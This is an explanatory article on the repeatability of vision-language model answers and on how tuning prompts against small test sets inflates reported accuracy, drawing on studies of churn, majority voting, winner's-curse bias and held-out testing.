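Repeated scores can also look steadier than they are. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) refined a prompt for scoring photographs of lecture boards from 1 to 10, then ran it 5,000 times on one photograph. It calls the results highly consistent because nearly all scores fell on two adjacent values. But the score for visuals was 8 in 3,041 runs and 7 in 1,893, so two runs picked at random would give the same score only about half the time. Their readability scores would match about three times in four.

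### Why a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical calculations would give identical answers. The calculations can differ because computers round sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

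The order in which the software adds numbers often changes because of other people's requests. To save time, a provider's server processes requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but a batch of a different size or shape can change the order of addition. The same photograph and prompt can then produce slightly different probabilities.

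Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied for most likely, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If "corrosion" and "shrinkage" are equally likely to five decimal places, rounding can decide between them, and the chosen token then influences everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds less variation in short answers, because they contain fewer tokens, and in models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. An instruction to reason at length could therefore make the final label a little less repeatable, even if the label becomes more accurate.

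### Did better prompts make answers more repeatable?

Three studies from 2026 measured both accuracy and repeatability under several prompts. Yang, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort thyroid nodules into five risk categories, three times per nodule (*Evaluating Consistency and Accuracy of GPT-4 Omni to Analyze Thyroid Ultrasound Features*). Zhu, Huang and colleagues had four models grade osteonecrosis (bone tissue death) in the hip, twice per input (*Prompt Configurations for Multimodal Large Language Models in Diagnosing and Staging Osteonecrosis*). De Menezes, Malaspina and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 twice on 40 X-rays of impacted lower molars (*Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation*).

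The hip study reports the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when grades differ between images but hardly at all between runs on the same image. Its accuracy figures are for telling early disease from late. The dental figures cover one of five questions, how the tooth lies in relation to the canal in the lower jaw.

| Task | What the model received | Repeatability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
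| Thyroid | Images | AC1 0.47 | 18.8% |
| Thyroid | Images with the nodule circled | AC1 0.78 | 42.5% |
| Thyroid | Circled images and three solved examples | AC1 0.82 | 79.2% |
| Hip | One image | ICC 0.51 | 65% |
| Hip | One image and a written description | ICC 0.97 | 78% |
| Hip | Several images | ICC 0.49 | 59% |
| Teeth | Plain prompt | 92.5% agreement | 17.5% |
| Teeth | Five steps and a final check | 85.0% agreement | 15.0% |
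| Teeth | Ten stages with 35 checks and other controls | 52.5% agreement | 77.5% |

In the thyroid study, circling the nodules made the answers steadier and more accurate. When asked to mark nodules itself, GPT-4o mostly marked the wrong place, so it had probably been judging different regions on different attempts. As with the marked chest X-rays, however, experts had already found the target. The solved examples are harder to assess, because the researchers tested them on 40 other nodules. About 64% of all the nodules were in the highest risk category, so always choosing that category would have scored about 64%.

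The hip study took its description from the findings section of the patient's radiology report, with diagnoses and stages removed. Given this description, the models' repeated grades agreed more closely (ICC 0.97) than those of surgeons who regraded images two weeks later (ICC 0.81). Both model runs used the same description, so the consistency is partly due to the radiologist who wrote the report. Sending more images instead of a description did not help.

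In the dental study, the longest prompt improved accuracy but reduced repeatability, and most of the fall in agreement came from the model no longer giving a default answer. With the plain prompt, kappa was only 0.38 despite 92.5% agreement, which implies a chance agreement of about 88%. The model must have given almost every X-ray the same classification, which was usually wrong. With the longest prompt, its answers varied from image to image, and kappa was 0.27.

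Even with the longest prompt, the model's answers were inconsistent. It changed its classification of 19 of the 40 X-rays on the second run. Only nine had been wrong on the first run, so at least ten of the changes affected images it had got right. Some of the changes may only reflect different phrasing, because De Menezes and colleagues could code an answer as "not evaluable" if it described the tooth as close to the canal but said that only a 3D scan could confirm contact. The accuracy of 77.5% is also uncertain, because two dental practitioners who judged the same outputs agreed with each other 85% of the time but with the reference radiologist only 37.5% of the time. The researchers say they can't tell whether the checks, the added detail or the length of the prompt made the difference.

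### Consistent across wordings

Rewording a prompt can change a score by more than ten points, but the strongest models often keep the same answers. When Restrepo and colleagues gave models four equivalent versions of a prompt about chest X-rays, Fleiss' kappa was 0.964 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.947 for GPT-5, while weaker open models were much less stable. The same two models followed the wrong patient's text in more than four out of five cases, so their answers may be stable because they rely on the text, which was the same in every version of the prompt.

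*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a medical VLM changed only 1.5% of its answers when the question was rephrased, but on 98.5% of the samples it was consistent without relying on the image. A user can detect this by repeating the test with the images removed or swapped.

Reasoning does not always make a model less sensitive to wording. In the eye-chart test, Wasif and colleagues compared each model's most common answer under two prompts, on charts where every letter pointed the same way. Grok's answers matched on 42% of these charts in fast mode and on all of them in thinking mode, while Gemini's matched on 75% in fast mode and 50% in thinking mode. The most common answer can stay the same even when a model gives more wrong answers. Claude's never changed between the prompts,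 although its accuracy over all charts and trials differed by eight or nine points.

### Counting what an edit breaks

A recovery is a case that the old prompt got wrong and the new one gets right, and a regression is the reverse. The change in accuracy reflects only the net change, which is recoveries minus regressions, so it can be small even when both are large. Churn is recoveries plus regressions.

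Suppose a new prompt raises accuracy on 100 images from 70 to 74:

| | Right with the new prompt | Wrong with the new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the old prompt | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Wrong with the old prompt | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

With 12 recoveries and 8 regressions, the net change is 4 and the churn is 20. An edit with four recoveries and no regressions would have the same net change, but a hospital that already relies on the old prompt would much prefer it. The eight regressions could also be more serious than the errors the edit corrected, for example if they are missed cancers and the corrected errors were false alarms.

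Some of the churn would have happened without any edit. If the model gets an image right with probability p under the old prompt, and runs are independent, the outcome for that image differs between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected churn from rerunning the old prompt is the sum of these probabilities over all images. Suppose the model always gets 55 of the 100 images right, always gets 15 wrong, and gets the other 30 right half the time. It scores 70 on average, and rerunning the old prompt changes about 15 outcomes. A churn of 20 is only slightly more than that, and the gain of four could easily be luck, since 20 coin tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time.

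If a rerun of the old prompt changes only two outcomes, most of the 20 changes come from the edit. The eight regressions are then real losses that the user can inspect and perhaps repair, but the net gain of four may not recur on other images. Running each prompt several times on the same images helps distinguish the effects of the edit from variation between runs.

The scoring program also has to stay the same when prompts are compared. Sinhal and colleagues replaced a program that searched the whole reply for a tissue name with one that read only the label line. The two programs disagreed on 193 of MedGemma's 10,004 labels, mostly because the old one had counted replies such as "background, no debris" as "debris". Scoring an old prompt with one program and a new prompt with the other would have added these disagreements to the count of labels that changed between prompts.

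### A study of individual outcomes

Mitra and Mahmud tracked recoveries and regressions during automatic prompt optimisation. Their text-only tasks covered law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which answered at a temperature of 0. The table shows five of the nine task-model combinations, scored on held-out test items.

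| Task and model | Accuracy, before and after | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 71.4%, 69.4% | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Legal hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 71.4%, 73.5% | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| Six exam subjects, GPT-4o mini | 75.1%, 77.2% | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |
| Instruction following, GPT-4.1 mini | 42.9%, 66.7% | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 mini | 44.7%, 71.1% | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |

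In five of the nine combinations, churn was at least five times the net change. On the 49 hearsay questions, which ask whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, 17 outcomes changed with one model and 13 with the other, but the net change was only one item for each. Large gains came with less churn relative to the net change, as the last two rows show.

Variation between reruns seems to explain little of this churn. When the researchers evaluated an unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following items, one outcome changed. Editing a different prompt for the same task and model changed ten. On 30 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved four in one evaluation of an unchanged prompt and three in another. The comparison is rough because these checks are small and the two instruction-following tests started from different prompts. The checks also covered only text tasks at a temperature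 of 0, and current VLMs that fix the temperature at 1 may vary more.

After each edit, Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser receives the text it changed and a list of the items the edit fixed or broke. They ran it on the hearsay task five times with the list and five times without it. With the list, an average of 3.1 of the 25 feedback items switched between right and wrong per round, compared with 5.2 without it. However, the net gain per round was about the same, and test accuracy fell by more than five points in both conditions.

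Gains were also smaller on new items. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose on average by 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items. Three of the 12 runs that improved on the validation items did slightly worse on the test items. The validation items had been used to help guide the edits and select the final prompt.

In a separate experiment, an earlier version of the optimiser raised the score much more when it could use the test questions as feedback. The original prompt scored 68.8% on 64 hearsay questions. The optimised prompt scored 73.4% when the optimiser never saw those questions, and 95.3% when it received them as feedback. An inspector who refines a prompt by reading the errors on all 50 photographs, then reports the score on the same 50, is also using the test items as feedback.

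### What repeated runs and voting add

If answers vary, a user can ask several times and take the most common answer, or the average if the answer is a number. Voting favors the answer the model already tends to give for an image, whether or not it is right, and changes nothing if the model always gives the same answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the runs are independent. If the model is right 60% of the time on a photograph, the majority of five runs is right 68% of the time, but if it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

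*Urban walkability through different lenses* (Wedyan, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's judgments with people's. The researchers showed the model 48 pairs of street photographs and asked which street was better for walking, in terms of qualities such as safety, comfort and liveliness. They asked about each pair 15 times, in a new chat each time. GPT-4o chose the same photograph every time for 41 pairs, and its choice varied for the other seven.

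The researchers describe asking repeatedly and averaging as a way to improve accuracy, but they did not compare the averaged answers with single ones. By their figures, a vote could have changed the chosen photograph in at most seven pairs. The 15 runs show which preferences are firm, which a single run cannot, but they can't bring a firm preference closer to people's. GPT-4o and the 174 survey participants leaned towards different photographs on comfort and liveliness, and repeating the question would only confirm the difference.

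Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) did test voting in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. They ran four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice cases. Most of the cases were difficult, and 59% of the human readers had answered the median case correctly. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80.

| Model | First run | Majority of 10 runs | Majority of 20 runs |
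|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 45.7% | 46.8% |

Only Claude's gain was statistically significant (P = 0.01), and it amounts to six cases. Part of it may reflect an unlucky first run, so the average accuracy of all 20 single runs would be a fairer baseline. Voting can often correct only a few errors. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, GPT-4o was right in all five runs on 86.2% of cases and in at least one run on 90.3%, so voting could affect accuracy only on the roughly 4% of cases where some runs were right and others wrong.

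Telling a model to repeat its answer and reconcile the results within a single reply is not a substitute for separate runs. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested a prompt that told three models to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results. On 286 radiology cases with images, accuracy did not differ significantly between this prompt, a basic prompt and a step-by-step prompt (P = 0.95). Within one reply, each attempt can draw on the earlier ones, so the attempts are not independent.

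Averaging reruns of one prompt also doesn't remove the effect of its wording. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, a text-only study, the typical ICC was 0.93 for a single answer and 0.99 for the mean of several, but results under different wordings of the question correlated at only 0.53 on average.

Repeated runs may be more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them. Han and colleagues found that the size of the majority helped to separate right answers from wrong ones in three of the four models. The chance that a correct answer had a larger majority than a wrong one was 79% for Gemini 3 Pro and 74% for GPT-5, where 50% is chance. For GPT-4o it was 58%, which is not significantly better than chance. Sinhal and colleagues found that agreement among five versions of a prompt also helped to identify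 MedGemma's errors on pathology images. The confidence that the model stated under their main prompt did not help, because it was the same number for 96% of the images. The inspector could run each photograph five times and check by eye those with a split vote, after confirming on labelled photographs that split votes contain more errors.

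## Why does tuning on a small test set overstate performance?

Tuning a prompt on a few images overstates its accuracy for two reasons. The best of several scores is usually partly due to luck, and a revised prompt can pick up rules that hold only for the images used to write it. When a user tries ten prompts on 50 images, luck alone can add ten percentage points to the best score. Nearly all the measurements come from text-only tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

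### Ten equally good prompts

Suppose the concrete inspector writes ten prompts, and each would label 70% of all concrete photographs correctly. The inspector doesn't know this and scores them on the same 50 photographs. The scores will differ from 70% because 50 photographs are a small sample, and some samples suit a prompt better than others. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

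standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of images) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

A typical score therefore differs from 70% by about 6.5 points, or three photographs, in either direction. These errors average out to zero, so the score of a prompt chosen in advance is unbiased. Choosing the prompt with the highest score introduces a bias. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.54 × 6.5, or about 10 points. The winning prompt will score near 80% on the test set and then get 70% of new photographs right.

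Revising a prompt until it reaches a target score has the same effect. Any one of these prompts has an 8% chance of getting at least 40 of the 50 photographs right. Over ten independent tries, the chance that at least one does is 56%. An inspector who stops on reaching 80% could easily get there without making the prompt any better.

Scores on the same photographs are not independent, because a blurred photograph defeats most prompts and a sharp one suits them all. Each prompt's error has a part that all ten share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so it has no influence on which prompt wins. If ρ is the correlation between the scores, the standard deviation of the remaining part is the standard error times √(1 − ρ), which gives:

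expected bias = 1.54 × 6.5 points × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the bias halves to five points, so the winner scores near 75%.

The inspector can estimate the correlation, ρ, from churn, the number of photographs whose correctness changes between two prompts. If both prompts are right 70% of the time, the expected churn is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 − ρ) times the number of photographs. For the inspector's 50 photographs, that is about five at a correlation of 0.75 and 21 at zero. The correlation can be much lower than 0.75. In one test by Mitra and Mahmud, prompt optimisation changed 17 of 49 outcomes while accuracy stayed near 70%, which implies a correlation below 0.2.

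The next table gives the expected bias, in percentage points, for prompts with a true accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.75.

| Images | Best of 2 prompts | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Using four times as many test images halves the bias, while trying ten times as many prompts raises it by much less than tenfold. A tiny test set is therefore more dangerous than a long prompt search.

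### When some prompts really are better

Real prompts differ in quality, and the one with the highest score is usually better than average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much of its lead is real. If s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e is that of each prompt's own error, then:

real share of the winner's lead = s² / (s² + e²)

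Suppose the true accuracies of the inspector's ten prompts vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the correlation is 0.75, so that e is 3.2 points. The winner will lead the average prompt by about 6.8 points, of which 3.1 points (46%) are real. It will score about 77%, but its true accuracy will be about 73%. The inspector is still right to choose it, but reporting 77% would overstate its accuracy by about 4 points.

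A user who repeatedly revises one prompt faces a similar problem at every step. The standard error of the difference between two prompts on the 50 photographs is about 4.6 points if their results have a correlation of 0.75. An edit that truly lowers accuracy by 4.6 points therefore has about a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than the old prompt, and in those cases the average measured gain is 2.4 points. If most edits are harmful, many of the edits the user keeps will be harmful too, even though each one raised the measured score.

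A prompt that scored well by chance can also lead the inspector to reject good edits. If the current prompt scored 80% but its true accuracy is 72%, a new prompt with a true accuracy of 75% will usually score below 80%, and the inspector will discard it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

### How large the bias is in automatic loops

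Hu and Tang measured the bias on text-only tasks, such as sorting questions into 50 types and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions, and the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. The researchers scored the results on 600 questions that were never used in this process. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace.

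The bias shrank as the set of questions used to choose the instruction grew. After 11 to 20 rounds, the loop's own score overstated the final instruction's accuracy by an average of 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256. These figures account for any error in the starting instruction's score. With 16 validation questions, the overstatement reached 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2, two optimisers that researchers have also used on medical images.

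The formula predicted the average bias well but not the bias in each task. For first-round edits chosen on 16 questions, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the measured overstatement 9.1. In one task, though, the formula predicted 5.9 points against a measured 1.9, and in another 7.0 against 12.9. A larger question set led to a better final instruction for question types but not for mathematics, where the main benefit was a more accurate score.

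Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, compared gains during tuning with the gains that luck alone would produce. They ran two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a reasoning model, with text-only questions. SkillOpt edits a page of written advice that the model reads before each question, and keeps an edit only if the score improves. To estimate the effect of luck, they took the difference in score between the old and new prompts on each question, flipped the signs at random so that no real gain remained, and kept the best of as many simulated prompts as the optimiser had tried.

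| Optimiser and task | Questions used to choose | Prompts scored | Gain while tuning | Typical gain from luck | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, reading several documents | 100 | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, reading several documents | 100 | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 50 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 100 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

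The two gains of 6.0 points look the same in a tuning log, but the one from the best of 20 attempts on 50 questions almost disappeared, while the one from the best of three attempts on 100 questions mostly remained. SkillOpt's loss of 6.2 points came from an edit that looked slightly helpful on the questions used to choose it.

Giummarra and colleagues also approximate the expected gain from luck by replacing the exact multiplier for the best of k attempts with √(2 ln k). For 20 attempts this gives 2.45 instead of 1.87, which overstates the bias by about a third. They describe the approximation as a rough guide, and their simulation is closer to the exact value. Both the approximation and the simulation treat the attempts as independent, although an optimiser usually bases each new prompt on an earlier one.

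Choosing a prompt by its test score produces some bias even when the test set is large. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports on 12 optimisation runs for detecting toxic comments, another text-only task. Each run had saved between 5 and 17 candidate prompts. Scoring all of them on 1,000 test comments suggested that each run had passed over a prompt 0.021 better than the one it returned. Picking the best prompt on half of the comments and scoring it on the other half ruled out a difference larger than 0.011. At least 0.010 of the apparent missed gain, or nearly half, therefore came from choosing on the test data.

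### Two prompts that tied on 24 examples

A small set can also fail to distinguish a good prompt from a bad one. In a text-only task from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, debated whether a passage supported each claim. An optimiser rewrote their role prompts. The table shows the original prompts and two of the rewritten sets.

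| Prompts | Right out of 24 development examples | Right out of 120 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 (62.5%) | 64 (53.3%) |
| Sceptic rewritten | 16 (66.7%) | 71 (59.2%) |
| Subject expert rewritten | 16 (66.7%) | 61 (50.8%) |

The two rewritten prompts tied on the development examples, and each beat the original by one example. On new examples, their scores were 8.3 points apart, and one did worse than the original. The standard error of a score near 67% on 24 examples is 9.6 points, so the tie was not good evidence that the two prompts were equally accurate.

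The better rewrite also has a selection problem, because it was the best of seven alternatives on the 120 examples. Its gain of 5.8 points has a P value of 0.016 as a single comparison, but 0.11 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the P value by seven to allow for the number of comparisons. Accuracy also varied by about 3.3 points when Ji reran the original prompts. A second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain of five points, which makes a real improvement more likely. The original prompts had declined to decide on all seven examples that the rewrite corrected in the first comparison.

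### Rules that fit only the tuning images

Luck in scoring can inflate a prompt's result even if nobody looks at the errors. Reading the errors adds another risk, because the prompt's author can write a rule that is true of the tuning images but false elsewhere. Suppose four of the inspector's six corrosion cracks run beside a drainpipe because those four come from the same car park. The model keeps calling them shrinkage cracks, so the inspector adds "If there is a drainpipe, answer corrosion crack." The score rises by up to four photographs, or eight points. The same gain will appear whenever the inspector repeats the test on those photographs, so repeated runs can reveal random variation in the model's answers but not that the rule fails elsewhere.

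Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, distinguish broad prompt rules from narrow ones. For counting objects in a text, a broad rule tells the model to list each item before counting, while a narrow one says that tomatoes count as vegetables. They define a prompt's inefficiency as its length in tokens multiplied by one minus the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A 300-token prompt whose rules apply to 40% of inputs on average would score 300 × 0.6 = 180, and a prompt whose rules always apply would score zero. The formula is mainly a way of thinking about the problem. Their software counts the tokens but relies on a language model to judge whether an edit has made the rules narrower.

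Fu and colleagues ran TextGrad, the optimiser that uses written criticism, on three-object logic puzzles for 12 rounds, and the prompt grew from 41 to 351 tokens. On new three-object puzzles, it scored 1.2 points higher than the starting prompt on one type and 5.3 points higher on the other. On seven-object puzzles, average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.2% by the ninth round, then fell to 39.8%. Testing only on three-object puzzles would not have shown this decline, just as the inspector's drainpipe rule would pass a test on other photographs of the same car park.

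Length alone doesn't explain the decline. Another optimiser, REVOLVE, ended with a 131-token prompt and scored 43.9% on the seven-object puzzles. Fu and colleagues' own method, which removes narrow rules during the search, scored 47.0% with a longer prompt of 160 tokens.

Part of the decline may come from changing the model as well as the puzzles. The optimiser tuned its prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, but the scores on puzzles about tracking seven shuffled objects are averages for two other models. On one of them, Llama-3-8B, the TextGrad prompt scored 38.0%, close to the 36.5% of a plain step-by-step prompt. When the researchers both tuned and tested on Llama-3-8B, TextGrad reached 47.6%. For Llama-3-8B, tuning on a different model seems to have lowered the score more than the harder puzzles did.

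### An answer key inside the prompt

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a prompt full of single answers, the narrowest possible kind of rule. Their text-only agent searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. A program that uses language models as judges scores each report from 0 to 1 for a correct answer and sound citations. GEPA revised the agent's prompt based on its failures on 24 training tasks and chose among seven versions by their scores on 24 validation tasks. The researchers then tested the chosen version on 500 tasks whose topics appeared in neither set.

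The validation score rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the 500 new tasks, the gain was 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The validation set overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6, but the improvement was real. Two further optimisation runs also gained more on validation (0.290 and 0.147) than on the new tasks (0.130 and 0.112).

About half of the winning prompt, 52% of one component and 39% of the other, consisted of training questions with their answers. These answers are unlikely to explain the inflated score, because the training and validation tasks covered different topics. They did not help on the training material either. On the 24 training questions themselves, the prompt's gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. On new questions about the same articles, the gain was smaller where the prompt contained an answer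 (0.071) than where it did not (0.154).

Lumer and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to selecting prompts on a small, noisily judged set, and the numbers are roughly consistent with this. Scores for individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.29, so the standard error on 24 tasks is about 0.06. The best of seven independent scores should then be about 0.08 too high, and the winning prompt scored 0.093 higher on validation than on the new tasks. The rest of the gap arose because the starting prompt scored 0.030 lower on validation than on the new tasks, which made the improvement look larger.

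A person could probably have found much of the improvement without an optimiser. The researchers removed the answers from the full prompt and kept the general advice, such as putting the answer first and checking that each cited page supports its claim. On 100 new tasks, this shorter prompt scored 0.047 higher than the starting prompt, while the full prompt scored 0.083 higher. With so few tasks, neither the shorter prompt's gain nor its shortfall against the full prompt was statistically significant.

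### A reported collapse from 62% to 34%

The largest reported loss comes from Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, another text-only study. Singh used a reimplementation of GEPA to tune prompts for GPT-4o mini on 30 difficult arithmetic problems and tested them on 50 others, with five runs. The model solved 62.4% of the test problems with the starting prompt and 34.0% with the optimised prompts. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, since each of the 30 problems accounts for 3.3% of the score, and a cluster of similar failures can push the prompt towards a strategy that suits only those problems.

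Other figures in the paper make this explanation uncertain. In the one run with published details, the starting prompt solved 33.3% of the 30 tuning problems, and Singh elsewhere gives about 33% as the model's starting accuracy. If 33% is the right baseline, the optimised prompts changed accuracy little. In that run, the score on the tuning problems also rose only to 40.0%, so the prompts had not fitted those problems closely. A difference between the two sets of problems, or in how the software scored them, could account for some of the drop.

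GEPA did not lower accuracy in Singh's other tests. On logic puzzles it scored 79.2%, the same as the starting prompt, and with a Llama model it scored 71.1% on arithmetic, compared with around 70% for the starting prompt. For someone with 30 examples, the study's more useful result may be that two handwritten step-by-step prompts scored 68.0% and 70.0% on the arithmetic test without any tuning.

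### Why a few examples can be enough

Many tuned prompts do hold up on new cases, and a branch of statistics helps explain why. A generalisation bound is a proof that, with a stated probability, the error on new cases will not exceed the error on the tuning cases by more than a certain margin. The simplest version applies when someone writes down K prompts before seeing any images:

margin = √(ln(K / δ) / (2 × number of images))

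Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With ten prompts, 50 images and δ of 0.1, the margin is 21 points. If the best prompt scores 80%, the inspector can be 90% sure that its true accuracy is above 58%. With 1,000 prompts, the margin rises only to 30 points, because it depends on the logarithm of K.

An optimiser does not choose from a fixed list, so Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, replace the length of the list with the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording. A prompt with a probability of one in a million is treated as if it had been picked from a list of a million. Short, natural sentences have relatively high probabilities, so they need only a small margin. "Does the photograph show rust along a bar?" therefore needs a smaller margin than a page-long prompt that lists exceptions for drainpipes.

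Madras and colleagues tested this on a text-only task, detecting hate speech, with 150 to 300 examples. A search for the prompt with the best guarantee on its error found "Is this hate speech?", which had an error of 13.1% on the tuning examples and 11.2% on new ones. A search for accuracy alone found a long prompt that listed characteristics such as race and religion. Its error was 8.7% on the tuning examples but 14.1% on new ones, close to the 14.5% of a simple handwritten question. The differences between prompts on new examples are within the margin of error, but only the long prompt did clearly better on the tuning examples than on new ones.

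The guarantee was weak. For "Is this hate speech?", the researchers report an upper limit of 46.8% on the error, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Their calculation leaves out a factor of 2 that appears in their formula. Including it raises the limit to 61%, although solving the underlying inequality exactly gives about 37%. With so few examples, standard theory usually can't guarantee even slightly better results than guessing.

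With more data, the limits can be close to the real error. Madras and colleagues describe 2023 work by Akinwande and colleagues on prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The limits in that work were often within a few percentage points of the test error on large image collections such as ImageNet. The image evidence in this debate concerns choosing the best caption for each class, which differs from writing instructions for a VLM.

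These guarantees depend on assumptions that people who tune prompts often break. The tuning images must be independent draws from the same population as future images. Ten photographs of one wall are closer to one independent draw than ten, and a guarantee based on images of one car park doesn't extend to a bridge. The researcher must also fix the language model that supplies the probabilities without using the images that score the prompt, setting aside separate images if any are needed. Finally, the guarantee applies to the tuning score plus its margin, not to the tuning score alone.

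The practical evidence is also mixed. Mitra and Mahmud found that about two thirds of the average tuning gain remained on new items. In the medical-image tests with 500 development images, where the bias should be small, most optimised prompts did better on held-out images, but some did worse.

### Undisclosed choice of prompts

Readers can allow for selection only if a paper reports how many prompts were tried. An accuracy of 80% on 50 images is more likely to be an overestimate if it comes from the best of 30 prompts than if it comes from the only prompt tried. The opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) compares undisclosed prompt revision with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. It coins the term PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") for changing prompts until the output agrees with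 a hypothesis. It also repeats a complaint by the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris that papers leave out the number and history of failed prompts.

Kosch and Feger go further and advise researchers to avoid language models for most data analysis. Their comparison fits best when no labels exist, because nothing then limits how far a researcher can steer the answer. The inspector has labels, and revising a prompt so that the model's answers match them is ordinary tuning. The tuning becomes misleading if the inspector reports the final score without mentioning the other prompts or that the same photographs guided the revisions.

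Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, looked for signs of such selection in published scores. They studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. These models take a short instruction, and a public leaderboard reports one score per task. For each of 11 text-only tasks, they used language models to generate about 40 plausible instructions, checked these by hand and scored every model with each one. For most of the models, the reported scores tended to be above the median across these instructions.

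Changing the instructions alone could change the models' ranking. When bge-large used its best instruction on each task and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. In a deliberately unfair comparison, where one model used its best instructions and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", and stress that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply publish the instruction that worked best during development. Above-median scores don't prove that this happened, because a developer's instruction may do better by resembling the wording used in training. Some reported scores, including several for the bge models, also fell well below the typical result.

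Picking the best prompt without disclosing the selection can mislead readers even when the test set is large enough that luck matters little. In the test of 61 prompts on VLMs, GPT-4o's best prompt scored about ten points above its trimmed mean across prompts on 1,730 exam questions with images. Sampling luck could explain only a small part of that gap. If a paper had published only the best score, the score would have been accurate for that prompt but a poor forecast for a reader who writes a different one.

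## How should a tuned prompt be tested?

The fairest test of a tuned prompt compares it with the old prompt on images that were not involved in writing or choosing the new one. Detecting a gain of five percentage points this way often takes several hundred images. With 50 images, a team can detect only very large gains, but it can limit the error in its results by trying few prompts and recording all of them.

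### Split, refine, choose, freeze

Suppose the concrete inspector now has 900 labelled photographs from 60 buildings. A sound test has five steps:

1. Split the photographs by building, so that all the pictures of one building go into the same set. A hospital would split by patient, and would ideally take the test images from a site or scanner that appears in no other set.
2. Refine the prompt on the development set, reading as many errors as necessary.
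3. Score a few candidate prompts on the validation set and choose one.
4. Freeze everything that affects the score: the wording, the model version, the settings, the scoring program and the rule for unreadable answers.
5. Score the old and new prompts on the held-out test set, with the same number of repeated runs for each, and report the result whatever it is.

If the inspector revises the prompt again after a disappointing result, the test photographs have become validation photographs, and the next test needs new ones.

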